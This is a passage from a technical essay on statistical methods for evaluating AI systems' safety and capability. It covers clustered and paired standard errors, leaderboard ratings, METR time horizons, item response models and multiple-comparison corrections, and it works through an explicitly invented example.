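Suppose a system gives no harmful answers to 480 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.6%. If they come from 24 scenarios and the correlation within a scenario is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 72 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 4%. Counting each scenario as a single trial gives a limit of 12%. The 12% limit applies to the share of scenarios in which prompts like these would draw at least one harmful answer, which may be what a safety team wants to know.

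In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. If a reader is deciding between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by ten. But this assumes the trials are roughly independent. If 480 clustered prompts are worth only 72 independent ones, a clean result multiplies the odds by just 1.4.

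### When the benchmark is the whole target

Clustering by scenario makes sense only if scenarios outside the benchmark matter. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) criticise the common advice to cluster whenever it changes the standard error. They argue that a researcher should cluster if the sample includes only some of the clusters in the population of interest, or if whole clusters received the same treatment. Otherwise, the researcher should not cluster, even if doing so would change the result a lot.

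Their simulated population has 100 clusters of 100,000 people each. A treatment raises the outcome by one unit in half of the clusters and lowers it by one unit in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The researcher samples 1% of the population at random, which in practice includes people from all 100 clusters. The clustered standard error is more than ten times the ordinary robust one, but over 10,000 repetitions the ordinary robust intervals had the right coverage and the clustered ones were much too wide. The treatment effect varies between clusters, but there are no unseen clusters in which it could differ.

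The 2023 journal version starts from the related puzzle of why researchers cluster by state but not by gender. One answer is that a study may leave out some states but will normally include both men and women.

Suppose system A is safer than B in half of the scenarios and less safe by the same amount in the other half. If those scenarios are the complete list that a safety team has to check, the team can be confident that the average difference is close to zero. If they are a small sample of the ways people misuse such systems, a different sample could easily have favoured A or B. A claim about the listed scenarios and a claim about misuse in general need different intervals, and the analyst can't work out from the results alone which claim the reader has in mind. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng drew a similar distinction in 2014, between estimates for the cases in hand and estimates for a larger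 population.

A benchmark can also cover much, but not all, of its target. If the 24 BioDisclose scenarios were a random half of the 48 that mattered, Claude's margin of error would be about 5 points instead of 7. The standard clustered error is too large in such cases because it assumes the benchmark contains only a tiny fraction of the relevant scenarios.

Most safety benchmarks are not random samples. Experts wrote the BioDisclose scenarios and chose them to be distinct, with four in each subject area. Intervals from resampling these scenarios therefore apply to scenarios that similar experts might have written under similar rules. Zhu and colleagues say that their intervals do not cover all possible biomedical misuse. Even so, the scenario seems a better unit to resample than the prompt for most readers, who want to know whether a system will help with dangerous biology in general, not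 just with 24 particular projects.

Resampling at the next level up, the six subject areas, would be a mistake unless the claim extends to new areas, because the researchers chose those six to cover the field. Abadie and colleagues show that using the largest clusters available, which economists often recommend to be safe, can make intervals unnecessarily wide even in large samples.

### Two named systems are not a sample of developers

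A buyer choosing between systems A and B wants to know which of the two is safer. Both systems are fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the prompts and from randomness in the answers. Resampling developers would make no sense here, because half of the resamples would contain the same system twice, leaving nothing to compare.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in AI systems, holds instead that ranking AI systems requires treating each system as a cluster. That is reasonable for a conclusion about AI systems in general, for instance that larger ones tend to refuse more. It doesn't apply to a ranking of named systems, because a reader who wants to know whether Claude ranks above Gemini on new prompts does not need to resample the systems.

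The proposal to treat both systems as wrong models of some true behaviour doesn't change this either. A badly behaved system is still the system under test, so its faults are part of its harm rate. Drawing other developers at random would not measure those faults any better.

### Claims about training methods

An interval for two trained systems does not show whether the method used to train one of them is better in general. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the data and the starting values of the parameters, so a second run of the same method would produce a somewhat different system. To support a claim about the method, the researcher has to train several systems with each method and resample the training runs.

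Suppose harm rates vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 3 points. If A and B each come from a single run of a different method, this variation gives the difference between the methods a standard error of 4.2 points. In the AdvBench example, combining this with the paired standard error of 1.34 gives a total of about 4.5. The interval for A minus B is still −7.6 to −2.4 for the two systems, but it is about −14 to 4 for the two methods. Adding prompts can reduce only the smaller of the two standard errors, and the researcher can't estimate the larger one from the data with only one run per method.

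Commercial systems usually differ in far more than one method. Zhu and colleagues point out that their ranking doesn't establish that any provider, training method or access policy is inherently safer.

### Claims about groups of developers

Resampling developers is appropriate when the claim is about a group, such as "open-weight systems are more harmful than closed ones". (Anyone can download an open-weight system's parameters.) Systems from one developer usually share data, training methods and safety rules, so the analyst should draw developers and keep each one's systems together. In rating data from Chatbot Arena, drawing whole families of related systems widens the intervals.

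*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI systems on 1,249 items built from 157 records of agents at work. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, the leading systems acted unsafely on 27% to 40% of items, compared with 58% to 83% for other general-purpose open-weight systems.

The researchers resampled the 157 records to test whether each system behaved worse without a safe option. This was right for that purpose, and the effect held for all 20 systems. But an interval computed this way would not support a general claim about open-weight systems, because every resample contains the same 20 systems. The groups also aren't split strictly by access, since the researchers counted GLM-5.1 among the leading systems although its weights are open. Capability may therefore explain much of the gap.

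BioDisclose provides strong evidence about its five systems on new scenarios but very weak evidence about American and Chinese developers as groups. Its three American systems all disclosed less than its two Chinese ones, and in five of the six comparisons between an American and a Chinese system, the test by scenario gave a p-value below 0.001. But each system comes from a different developer, and there are only ten ways to divide five developers into groups of three and two. Two of those divisions produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.2.

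If a regulator wants the average harm rate of the newest systems from five named companies, the analyst can test all of those systems and has no reason to resample the companies. The analyst needs to treat the companies as a sample only when making a claim about other companies or later systems.

### When there are too few clusters

Suppose five developers each offer a closed system and an open-weight one. Each developer's closed system has the lower harm rate, by 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 points, an average of 6. A bootstrap over developers gives an interval of 3.4 to 9.2 points, which looks convincing.

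The interval is less reliable than it looks, because five developers can be drawn from five with replacement in only 126 different ways, ignoring order. Running the bootstrap 10,000 times repeats those same 126 samples, all of which have averages between 2 and 12 points. The problem is much smaller with 24 scenarios, which give about 16 trillion different samples.

A sign-flip test shows the limit more clearly. If open and closed systems were equally safe, each developer's difference would be equally likely to favour either. The analyst therefore computes the average difference under all 32 combinations of signs and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here only the observed average and its exact opposite are, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, the smallest possible with five developers. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six developers,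 and with six, all the differences must point the same way.

Another remedy is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution, which allows for the difficulty of estimating a variance from few clusters. For five clusters the multiplier is 2.78, which gives an interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points in this example, much wider than the bootstrap's. If the developers' differences are normally distributed, this interval has exactly 95% coverage, whereas a multiplier of 1.96 gives 88%. But the interval excludes zero only because of the assumption of normality, which five differences are too few to test.

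The correction can matter even with 24 clusters. For Gemini minus DeepSeek, Zhu and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of −24.0 to −0.4 points, which just excludes zero. Using the t multiplier of 2.07 and correcting the bootstrap's slight underestimate of the standard error widens the interval by about 8%, to roughly −25.2 to 0.2, which includes zero. Their sign-flip test over scenarios gives a p-value of 0.056, which agrees better with the wider interval.

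*GYROval* cites the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. The rate should be somewhat closer to 5% for a simple average over clusters of equal size. It can be further off for regressions with unequal clusters, because one large cluster may dominate the result.

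Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap. Its most common form keeps every cluster in each resample and, for each one, randomly chooses whether to flip the signs of all its deviations from the fitted model. It usually works better than the ordinary cluster bootstrap with a dozen or two clusters. With five, there are only 32 possible combinations of signs. Variants that multiply the deviations by more than two possible values produce a smoother distribution, but they don't add information about developers outside the sample.

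A Bayesian model with a separate effect for each cluster had the best coverage when Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with few clusters. With five developers, though, its interval depends heavily on what the analyst assumes in advance about how much developers differ. Assuming small differences gives a narrower interval from the same data than assuming large ones. Analysts who use this model should show the results under several assumptions.

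Collecting more clusters is the most dependable solution, and it is much easier for scenarios than for developers. A benchmark team can write another 50 scenarios, but only a few companies train leading AI systems, so the analyst can list each developer's result and limit the interval to the named systems.

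## Ratings and curves fitted to evaluation results

A leaderboard rating, unlike a harm rate, has meaning only within the statistical model that produced it. The same is true of the "time horizons" that the evaluation group METR reads off a fitted curve. If the rating model or curve is wrong, the analyst has to work out what the number estimates before putting an interval around it.

### From votes to ratings

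The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each system a strength $\xi$. The chance that a voter prefers A's answer to B's depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}$$

The log odds of a win for A are therefore $\xi_A-\xi_B$. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174 and add a constant, so a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. At a 50-point gap, the higher-rated system should win 57% of the votes.

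The model can match any win rate between two systems exactly, but it can fail with three or more because it requires the log odds of A beating C to equal the log odds of A beating B plus the log odds of B beating C. Suppose people vote on which answer is safer, and prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Each preference has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 55% of the time, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly.

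With equal numbers of votes on each pair, maximum likelihood still rates A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C. These ratings imply that A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time.

The best-fitting ratings also depend on which pairs people vote on. If 80% of the votes compared A with B and 10% went to each of the other pairs, A's lead over B would grow from 35 points to 64, although nobody's preferences had changed.

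### How Chatbot Arena defined its rating

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the voting site when it had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 systems. They defined the systems' ratings as the Bradley-Terry strengths that together predict votes with the lowest average log loss. They did not assume that the Bradley-Terry model was correct, so the ratings are the best-fitting parameters of a misspecified model.

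They took that average over a population in which every pair of systems is equally likely. This would settle the ambiguity in the example by making the 35-point gap the target. The site showed closely matched pairs more often, so the method weights each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair.

Chiang and colleagues cited Huber and White for the robust standard error and compared it with a pivot bootstrap. The bootstrap refits the ratings to resampled votes and reflects the resulting spread around the original estimate. On a replay of 213,576 real votes, the intervals from the two methods often looked the same. The robust intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and slightly narrower in large ones, so the researchers chose them.

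In the simulations, the robust intervals contained the true ratings at about the stated rate, regardless of how many systems were compared. But the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, so these simulations did not test how the intervals perform when the model is wrong.

The site used these intervals to rank the systems. A system's rank was one plus the number of systems whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Because this ranking uses all the intervals at once, Chiang and colleagues widened them so that all of them would be correct simultaneously 95% of the time.

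### A test on 1.8 million votes

Chatbot Arena's votes depart predictably from the rating model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 systems, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that people judge two similar systems on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than the ratings imply.

To test this, they multiplied the rating gap by a factor $k$ that depends on how closely two systems are related:

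$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})}=k\,(\xi_A-\xi_B)$$

For unrelated systems, $k$ is 1. For two versions of one system it was 1.37, which raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. It was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, and 1.12 for other systems from the same developer. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other systems implied 60.3%.

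The interval for the estimate of 1.37 runs from 1.20 to 1.76 when the researchers resample whole families of systems, and is narrower when they resample pairs or voters. Families seem the right unit for a claim about related systems in general. There were only 17 pairs of versions, from 12 families.

The size of the effect also depends on how ties are counted. The main analysis dropped them. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, as the site does, lowers the factor for versions to 1.19. The same kind of analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a factor of 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37. This result agrees with the earlier one but would not establish the effect by itself.

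The correction hardly changed the leaderboard. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.9999, and no system moved by more than 8 points. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated systems, for which the model works well.

The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. On votes held out from the fitting, the ordinary ratings gave log odds between related systems that were about 9% too close to even. The simplest remedy is to collect votes that compare the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. An estimate from votes comparing each system with other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes they added.

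### What a robust standard error repairs

Suppose each pair in the three-system example gets 1,000 independent votes. The model-based and robust standard errors for A's lead over B are both 9.0 points, so the interval around the 35-point lead runs from 17 to 53 points. But people prefer A to B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a 70-point gap, well outside the interval.

The interval correctly describes the best-fitting gap, which is 35 points for this population of votes, but a reader who uses it to predict the next vote between A and B will be misled.

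The two standard errors are so similar because a single vote has only two outcomes. For votes between A and B, the squared error in the fitted win rate is $0.05^2=0.0025$, which is tiny compared with the variance of a vote, 0.24. The model can therefore be wrong about every pair while the robust standard error barely differs from the ordinary one.

Robust methods help more when votes are not independent. In the data that Bakshi and colleagues used, the variance of the results was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. If correlated votes explain all of the excess, for instance because the same people vote repeatedly, standard errors should be about 31% larger. Some of the excess may instead come from pairs that the model fits badly. As with repeated answers to one prompt, the robust formula corrects for dependence only if the analyst groups the votes.

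### Ratings that don't assume the model

Another approach is to define the rating directly from people's preferences, most simply as a system's average win rate against all the others. In the example, this is 57.5% for A, 50% for B and 42.5% for C. These figures describe the population of votes even though no set of Bradley-Terry strengths fits it.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, put several such ratings into one framework. For a prompt $X$, let $\mu(X)$ be the probabilities of each voting result for every pair of systems. The target is

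$$\theta=\text{E}[F(\mu(X))]$$

where $F$ is a formula that the analyst chooses. It can give the average win rate or a score similar to Google's PageRank. It can also give the strengths that come closest to the log odds for all pairs, which equal the Bradley-Terry strengths if that model is correct.

Most prompts have votes on only a few pairs, so the analyst has to estimate the rest:

1. Split the data into parts, and train a machine-learning model on all but one part to predict the votes in the part left out.
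2. Calculate the ratings from the predicted probabilities.
3. Correct them with the prediction errors on the real votes, giving more weight to pairs that the site rarely showed and to pairs that affect the rating strongly.

The third step is essential. In simulations with sample sizes from 1,000 to 3,000, "95%" intervals without this correction contained the true value only 5% to 20% of the time. With it, coverage was 94% to 97% for average win rates and 85% to 90% for the Bradley-Terry version, which is still somewhat low. A method that assumed the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate when the simulated votes followed that model exactly, but the flexible method did better when they didn't.

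The new rankings largely agreed with the published one on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing 20 systems. The method becomes unstable if the site almost never shows some pairs of systems, and it can be biased if something the analyst hasn't recorded affects which votes are collected.

Average win rate can be well defined and still be the wrong target, because it depends on which systems are on the list. If the site added a weak system that A beats 90% of the time and B beats 95% of the time, A's lead in average win rate would shrink from 7.5 points to about 3.3. With four copies of the weak system on the list, B would be ahead, even though people still preferred A to B 60% of the time.

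### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a Chatbot Arena data set moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker systems, ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives such losses a low probability, so each one lowers the loser's rating more than a loss to an equal would.

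Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used calculus to approximate the effect of removing each vote, dropped the most influential ones and refitted the ratings exactly. The reversals they report are therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also cause a reversal.

MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive. Changing its top-ranked system took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The problem also occurs outside AI. In a similar ranking of basketball teams, 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

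A confidence interval describes how the result would vary if chance selected a different set of votes. Dropping the few votes that most support the result shows how much it depends on them. About 14% of bootstrap resamples would leave out both decisive votes, but they would also drop and duplicate thousands of others at random, with effects in both directions.

The percentage of the data that must be dropped to reverse a ranking can look alarmingly small even when the evidence is good. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The lead is two standard errors, and reversing it means dropping 201 of A's votes, or 2% of the total. If A wins by 501,000 to 499,000, the lead is again two standard errors, but dropping 0.2% of the votes is enough to reverse it. In the AdvBench example, reversing the order would require dropping 27 of the 520 prompts, about 5%.

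In the Chatbot Arena data, though, the small number of votes suggests that the top two systems were practically tied. A leaderboard that reported an interval for the difference between them would show this better than the order alone. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that moving one system above another by more than their confidence intervals took on average 13 times as many altered votes as just reversing their order. Even so, changing fewer than 5% of the votes was enough on several data sets.

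Dropping votes helps find odd records worth checking. It also gives a rough idea of how easily someone could manipulate the ranking, which a confidence interval doesn't measure.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, using the time that a skilled person would need. It is a measure of capability rather than harm, but it often appears in arguments about AI risk. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains, the method fits a logistic curve to a system's successes and failures. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

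$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) computes its intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each resample. The suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families, usually with eight attempts per task. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, mostly because the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

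The bootstrap refits the same kind of curve to every resample, so it doesn't account for a curve of the wrong shape. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's top-scoring system in March 2026, occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed all of the system's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% later, so a system can get a longer horizon by doing worse on easy tasks.

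METR tried several other reasonable curves. For recent systems, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, though the results generally stayed inside the published intervals. The intervals don't account for errors in the estimated human times. Correcting for those errors might lower the Opus 4.6 horizon by another 25% to 40%, but METR considers that figure very uncertain.

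An earlier note by METR (2026) says that a suite this small can't support many more parameters, which is a reason to keep the curve simple. The curve is only a convenient summary. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that an exponential curve gave similar rankings and similarly sized horizons on a set of mathematics problems.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data with a flexible curve. It finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which can happen when an interval allows for new tasks but not for a different curve.

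METR also bootstraps each system separately, so its intervals aren't suited to comparing two systems. Suppose the horizons are 12 and 6 hours, each with an interval that extends by a factor of two in each direction. Treating them as independent gives a ratio of 2 with an interval from about 0.75 to 5.3. But both systems attempt the same tasks. If the errors in their log horizons had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.1, which excludes equal horizons. An analyst could get a paired interval from real data by drawing one set of tasks in each resample and refitting both curves to it.

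Refitting can also fail on some resamples. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of METR's data, drew 1,000 resamples of task families and excluded any interval for which more than 5% of the fits failed.

### Item response models

Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of each question from the results themselves, whereas METR takes it from human times. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version with two numbers per question. If "success" means a safe answer, the chance that system $i$ succeeds on prompt $j$ is

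$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

If every prompt has the same discrimination, this is the Bradley-Terry model with prompts as the opponents. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to rate 21 AI graders and the test items together, where a grader "beats" an item by judging it correctly. The graders don't all have to judge the same items, because the model accounts for differences in item difficulty.

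When two systems answer the same prompts, the model adds less. Once the prompt parameters are known, the best estimate of a system's ability satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j y_{ij}=\sum_j a_j P_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The order of the systems therefore depends only on the sum on the left. With equal discriminations, that order is the same as the order by harm rate.

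When prompts have unequal discriminations, ranking systems by ability can give a different order from ranking them by harm rate. Suppose three prompts have discriminations of 3, 1 and 1. System A is safe only on the first prompt, for a weighted score of 3, while B is safe only on the other two, for a weighted score of 2. The model gives A the higher ability, although A gave twice as many harmful answers. That could be reasonable if the first prompt is the best test of a general tendency towards safety, but someone who wants to know how often each system causes harm should use the harm rate.

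Researchers have begun to apply these models to safety tests, as in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), but intervals are not yet routine. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that one recent model of AI benchmarks chose questions using only point estimates. It adds credible intervals for each system's ability and the probability that two systems really differ. A Laplace approximation normally calculates the width of these intervals from the curvature of the fitted model, much as a model-based standard error does, so their accuracy depends on the model being roughly right.

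### Choosing between statistical models

The Takeuchi criterion suits problems like these, where an analyst has several fitted models and wants to know which would predict new results best. It is also much easier to apply here than to neural networks. A Bradley-Terry fit to 129 systems has only 128 free ratings, so the matrices it requires are easy to compute.

In Bakshi and colleagues' main data, adding the three factors for related systems to the Bradley-Terry model raised the log likelihood by 88.8, while Akaike's correction for three parameters is 3. If the extra variation, a factor of 1.71, applied equally to every parameter, a Takeuchi correction computed from properly grouped votes would be about 5.1, and the larger model would still be clearly preferred. In the smaller 2025 data, the gain was about 6.7, and the corresponding corrections were 3 and 3.4.

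The choice of correction can matter more for time horizons. If all eight attempts at a task always had the same outcome, Takeuchi's correction with tasks as the unit would be about 8 per parameter, while Akaike's would still be 1. Real attempts are less uniform, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Akaike's criterion would therefore penalize complicated curves too little.

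Researchers usually test the models on held-out data instead. METR left out one task family at a time and found that a single slope $\beta$ shared by all systems predicted better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, and their flexible curves beat the shared-slope version on all 12 measures. Leaving out whole families serves the same purpose as grouping them in the Takeuchi correction but doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

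The model that predicts best overall may not be best for a particular question. Bakshi and colleagues' full correction also adjusts how often related systems tie. On held-out votes from the main data, nearly all of its improvement came from predicting ties. An analyst who wants the odds between two versions of a system should compare the candidate models on votes between versions that did not end in a tie.

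## One comparison computed by each method, and how to report it

Most comparisons of two AI systems involve only a list of verdicts, not a fitted rating. The invented verdicts below show what each method does with the same data.

Two new systems, again called A and B, each answer 200 harmful prompts, ten from each of 20 misuse scenarios. A grader marks 24 of A's answers as harmful (12%) and 36 of B's (18%), so the score difference is −6 percentage points.

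| | B harmful | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 18 | 6 |
| A safe | 18 | 158 |

The two systems got different verdicts in only four of the 20 scenarios. In each of three, B failed six prompts that A passed, and in the fourth, A failed six that B passed.

### From unpaired to clustered

An analyst who ignores the fact that both systems answered the same prompts simply adds the two variances:

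$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}+\frac{0.18\times0.82}{200}}\approx3.6\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is −13.0 to 1.0, so the analyst can't tell which system is safer.

With pairing, the difference $d_i$ is 1 on six prompts, −1 on 18 and 0 on the other 176. The squared deviations from the mean of −0.06 add up to 23.28, which gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{23.28}{199\times200}}\approx2.4\text{ points}$$

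and an interval of −10.7 to −1.3. Now A looks safer. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the 24 prompts with different verdicts, agrees, with a p-value of 0.023.

Both calculations treat the 200 prompts as independent. To allow for the scenarios, the analyst adds up the differences within each one. The totals are −6 in three scenarios, 6 in one and 0 in 16, with an average of −0.6. The clustered standard error is therefore

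$$\frac{\sqrt{3\times(-5.4)^2+6.6^2+16\times0.6^2}}{200}=\frac{\sqrt{136.8}}{200}\approx5.8\text{ points}$$

The interval widens to −17.5 to 5.5 and includes zero again. The variance is 5.9 times what it was when the prompts were treated as independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.54 between differences in the same scenario. The 200 prompts give about as much information as 34 independent ones.

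With only twenty clusters, the small-sample corrections matter a little. Multiplying by $\sqrt{20/19}$ raises the standard error to 6.0 points, and using the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.09. The cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 5.8 points, the same as the uncorrected formula. The middle 95% of the resampled differences runs from −18 to 6 points. Both endpoints are whole numbers because every resampled difference is a multiple of 3 points.

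| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.6 | −13.0 to 1.0 |
| Paired by prompt | 2.4 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| Paired, robust formula without clusters | 2.4 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| Paired, clustered by scenario | 5.8 | −17.5 to 5.5 |
| The same with small-sample corrections | 6.0 | −18.6 to 6.6 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 5.8 | −18 to 6 |

A sign-flip test over scenarios gives even weaker evidence for A's lead. Only four scenarios show a difference between the systems, so there are 16 possible combinations of signs. Ten of these give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.625. Even if all four differences had favoured A, the p-value would have been 0.125.

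An outsider could not work out the clustered standard error from the two harm rates, or even from the table of 200 verdicts. Suppose the 18 prompts on which only B failed had each come from a different scenario, and six of those scenarios had each also contained one prompt on which only A failed. The table would be identical, but the clustered standard error would be 1.1 points instead of 5.8.

The wide interval is right for a claim about new scenarios. If a safety team cares only about these 20 scenarios, then only the choice of prompts within each scenario is random, and the interval is roughly −9.2 to −2.8. The team could then say with some confidence that A is safer on them.

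To support the more general claim, the team needs more scenarios. Even an unlimited number of new prompts for the same 20 scenarios would lower the corrected standard error only from 6.0 to about 5.8 points. If new scenarios varied as much as these, the team would need about 160 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

### What the robust methods add

The robust formula without clusters gives the same interval as ordinary pairing, and with clusters it is the clustered formula.

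The information criteria compare two statistical models of the verdicts, one with a common harm rate of 15% and one with separate rates of 12% and 18%. If all 400 verdicts are treated as independent, the log likelihood is 1.42 higher with separate rates. Akaike's criterion subtracts 1 for the extra rate, which reduces the difference to 0.42, or 0.84 on the doubled scale that most software reports. This weakly favors separate rates, but the calculation doesn't account for the pairing or the scenarios.

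Takeuchi's penalty for each separate rate is also 1 if the prompts are independent. With the prompt as the unit, the penalty for the common rate is 1.53 because A and B tend to fail on the same prompts. Using two rates instead of one therefore adds only 0.47 to the penalty, and the lead of the model with separate rates grows to 0.95.

With the scenario as the unit, the penalty for the second rate is between 1.9 and 3.3, depending on where the 18 shared failures lie. Even the lowest penalty exceeds the gain of 1.42, so Takeuchi's criterion now selects the common rate. The result changed for the same reason that the interval widened, and the criterion still gives no range for the difference.

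Vuong's test of which system is closer to the truth can't be run because the data contain no log scores. If the analyst uses harm as the loss, the test is the same as the paired comparison, with a $z$ of −2.5 by prompt and −1.0 by scenario.

Pairing changed the verdict by moving zero outside the interval, and clustering by scenario changed it back by moving zero inside again. Allowing for a wrong statistical model made no difference until the analyst also specified which prompts came from the same scenario.

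### Correcting for several comparisons

With five systems instead of just A and B, there are ten pairs to compare. The 95% interval for each pair has a 5% chance of excluding zero when the two systems are equally safe. If all five are equally safe and their errors are independent and similar in size, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 29%.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's correction is less strict. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Both corrections keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how the comparisons are related.

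If the prompt-level p-value of 0.023 in the invented data had been the smallest of ten, either correction would have raised it to 0.23. A's apparent lead could therefore have lost statistical significance even with 200 independent prompts.

Zhu and colleagues applied Holm's correction to the ten pairs of systems in BioDisclose, and nine remained significant. Bonferroni's correction would have left six, based on unadjusted p-values calculated from their adjusted ones. Under Holm, only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was not significant (p = 0.056). It wasn't significant before the correction either, because Holm's method leaves the largest p-value unchanged.

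Their published intervals, however, are ordinary 95% intervals for one pair at a time. A reader who wants all ten intervals to be right at once at least 95% of the time needs a multiplier of 2.8, as for the best of ten variants. This makes each interval 43% wider.

Subgroups count as comparisons too. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Comparing two equally safe systems in all 112 combinations would produce five or six false differences on average. Anthropic traced most of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 to one policy area, illegal substances. A difference found only by looking through all 16 areas needs a correction for multiple comparisons or, better, a test on new data.

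Three weeks later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although the systems are related and the two tests probably share many prompts.

Deciding which comparisons to count takes some judgement, but a sensible rule is to include every one the analyst would have reported if the result had been striking. A single main comparison chosen before seeing any results needs no correction.

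### A reporting procedure

Besides the paired results, Miller's suggested tables list the number of questions and clusters. Safety comparisons also need the number of comparisons and the grader's errors. In order, a report should:

1. State the target quantity, including what counts as harmful, which version of each system was tested, and whether the claim extends to new scenarios.
2. Name the resampling unit and give the number of units as well as the number of prompts.
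3. Give the paired difference and its standard error, along with each system's own rate.
4. Give an interval for the difference, with its level and the method used to compute it.
5. Say how many comparisons the analysts made, which one they chose in advance, and how they corrected for the rest.
6. Give the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately for each system, with the number of answers that people labelled.

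The first step, deciding how to count blocked requests, can change the numbers as much as any later one. In BioDisclose, the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 93 of the 480 requests before the system could answer. Counting those as refusals, as Zhu and colleagues do, gives a disclosure rate of 21.5%, which is the figure a customer choosing a product needs. Someone studying how the system behaves without the filter needs the rate with those requests left out, which is 26.6%.

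For the invented data, with some equally invented grader checks, the whole report fits in a paragraph:

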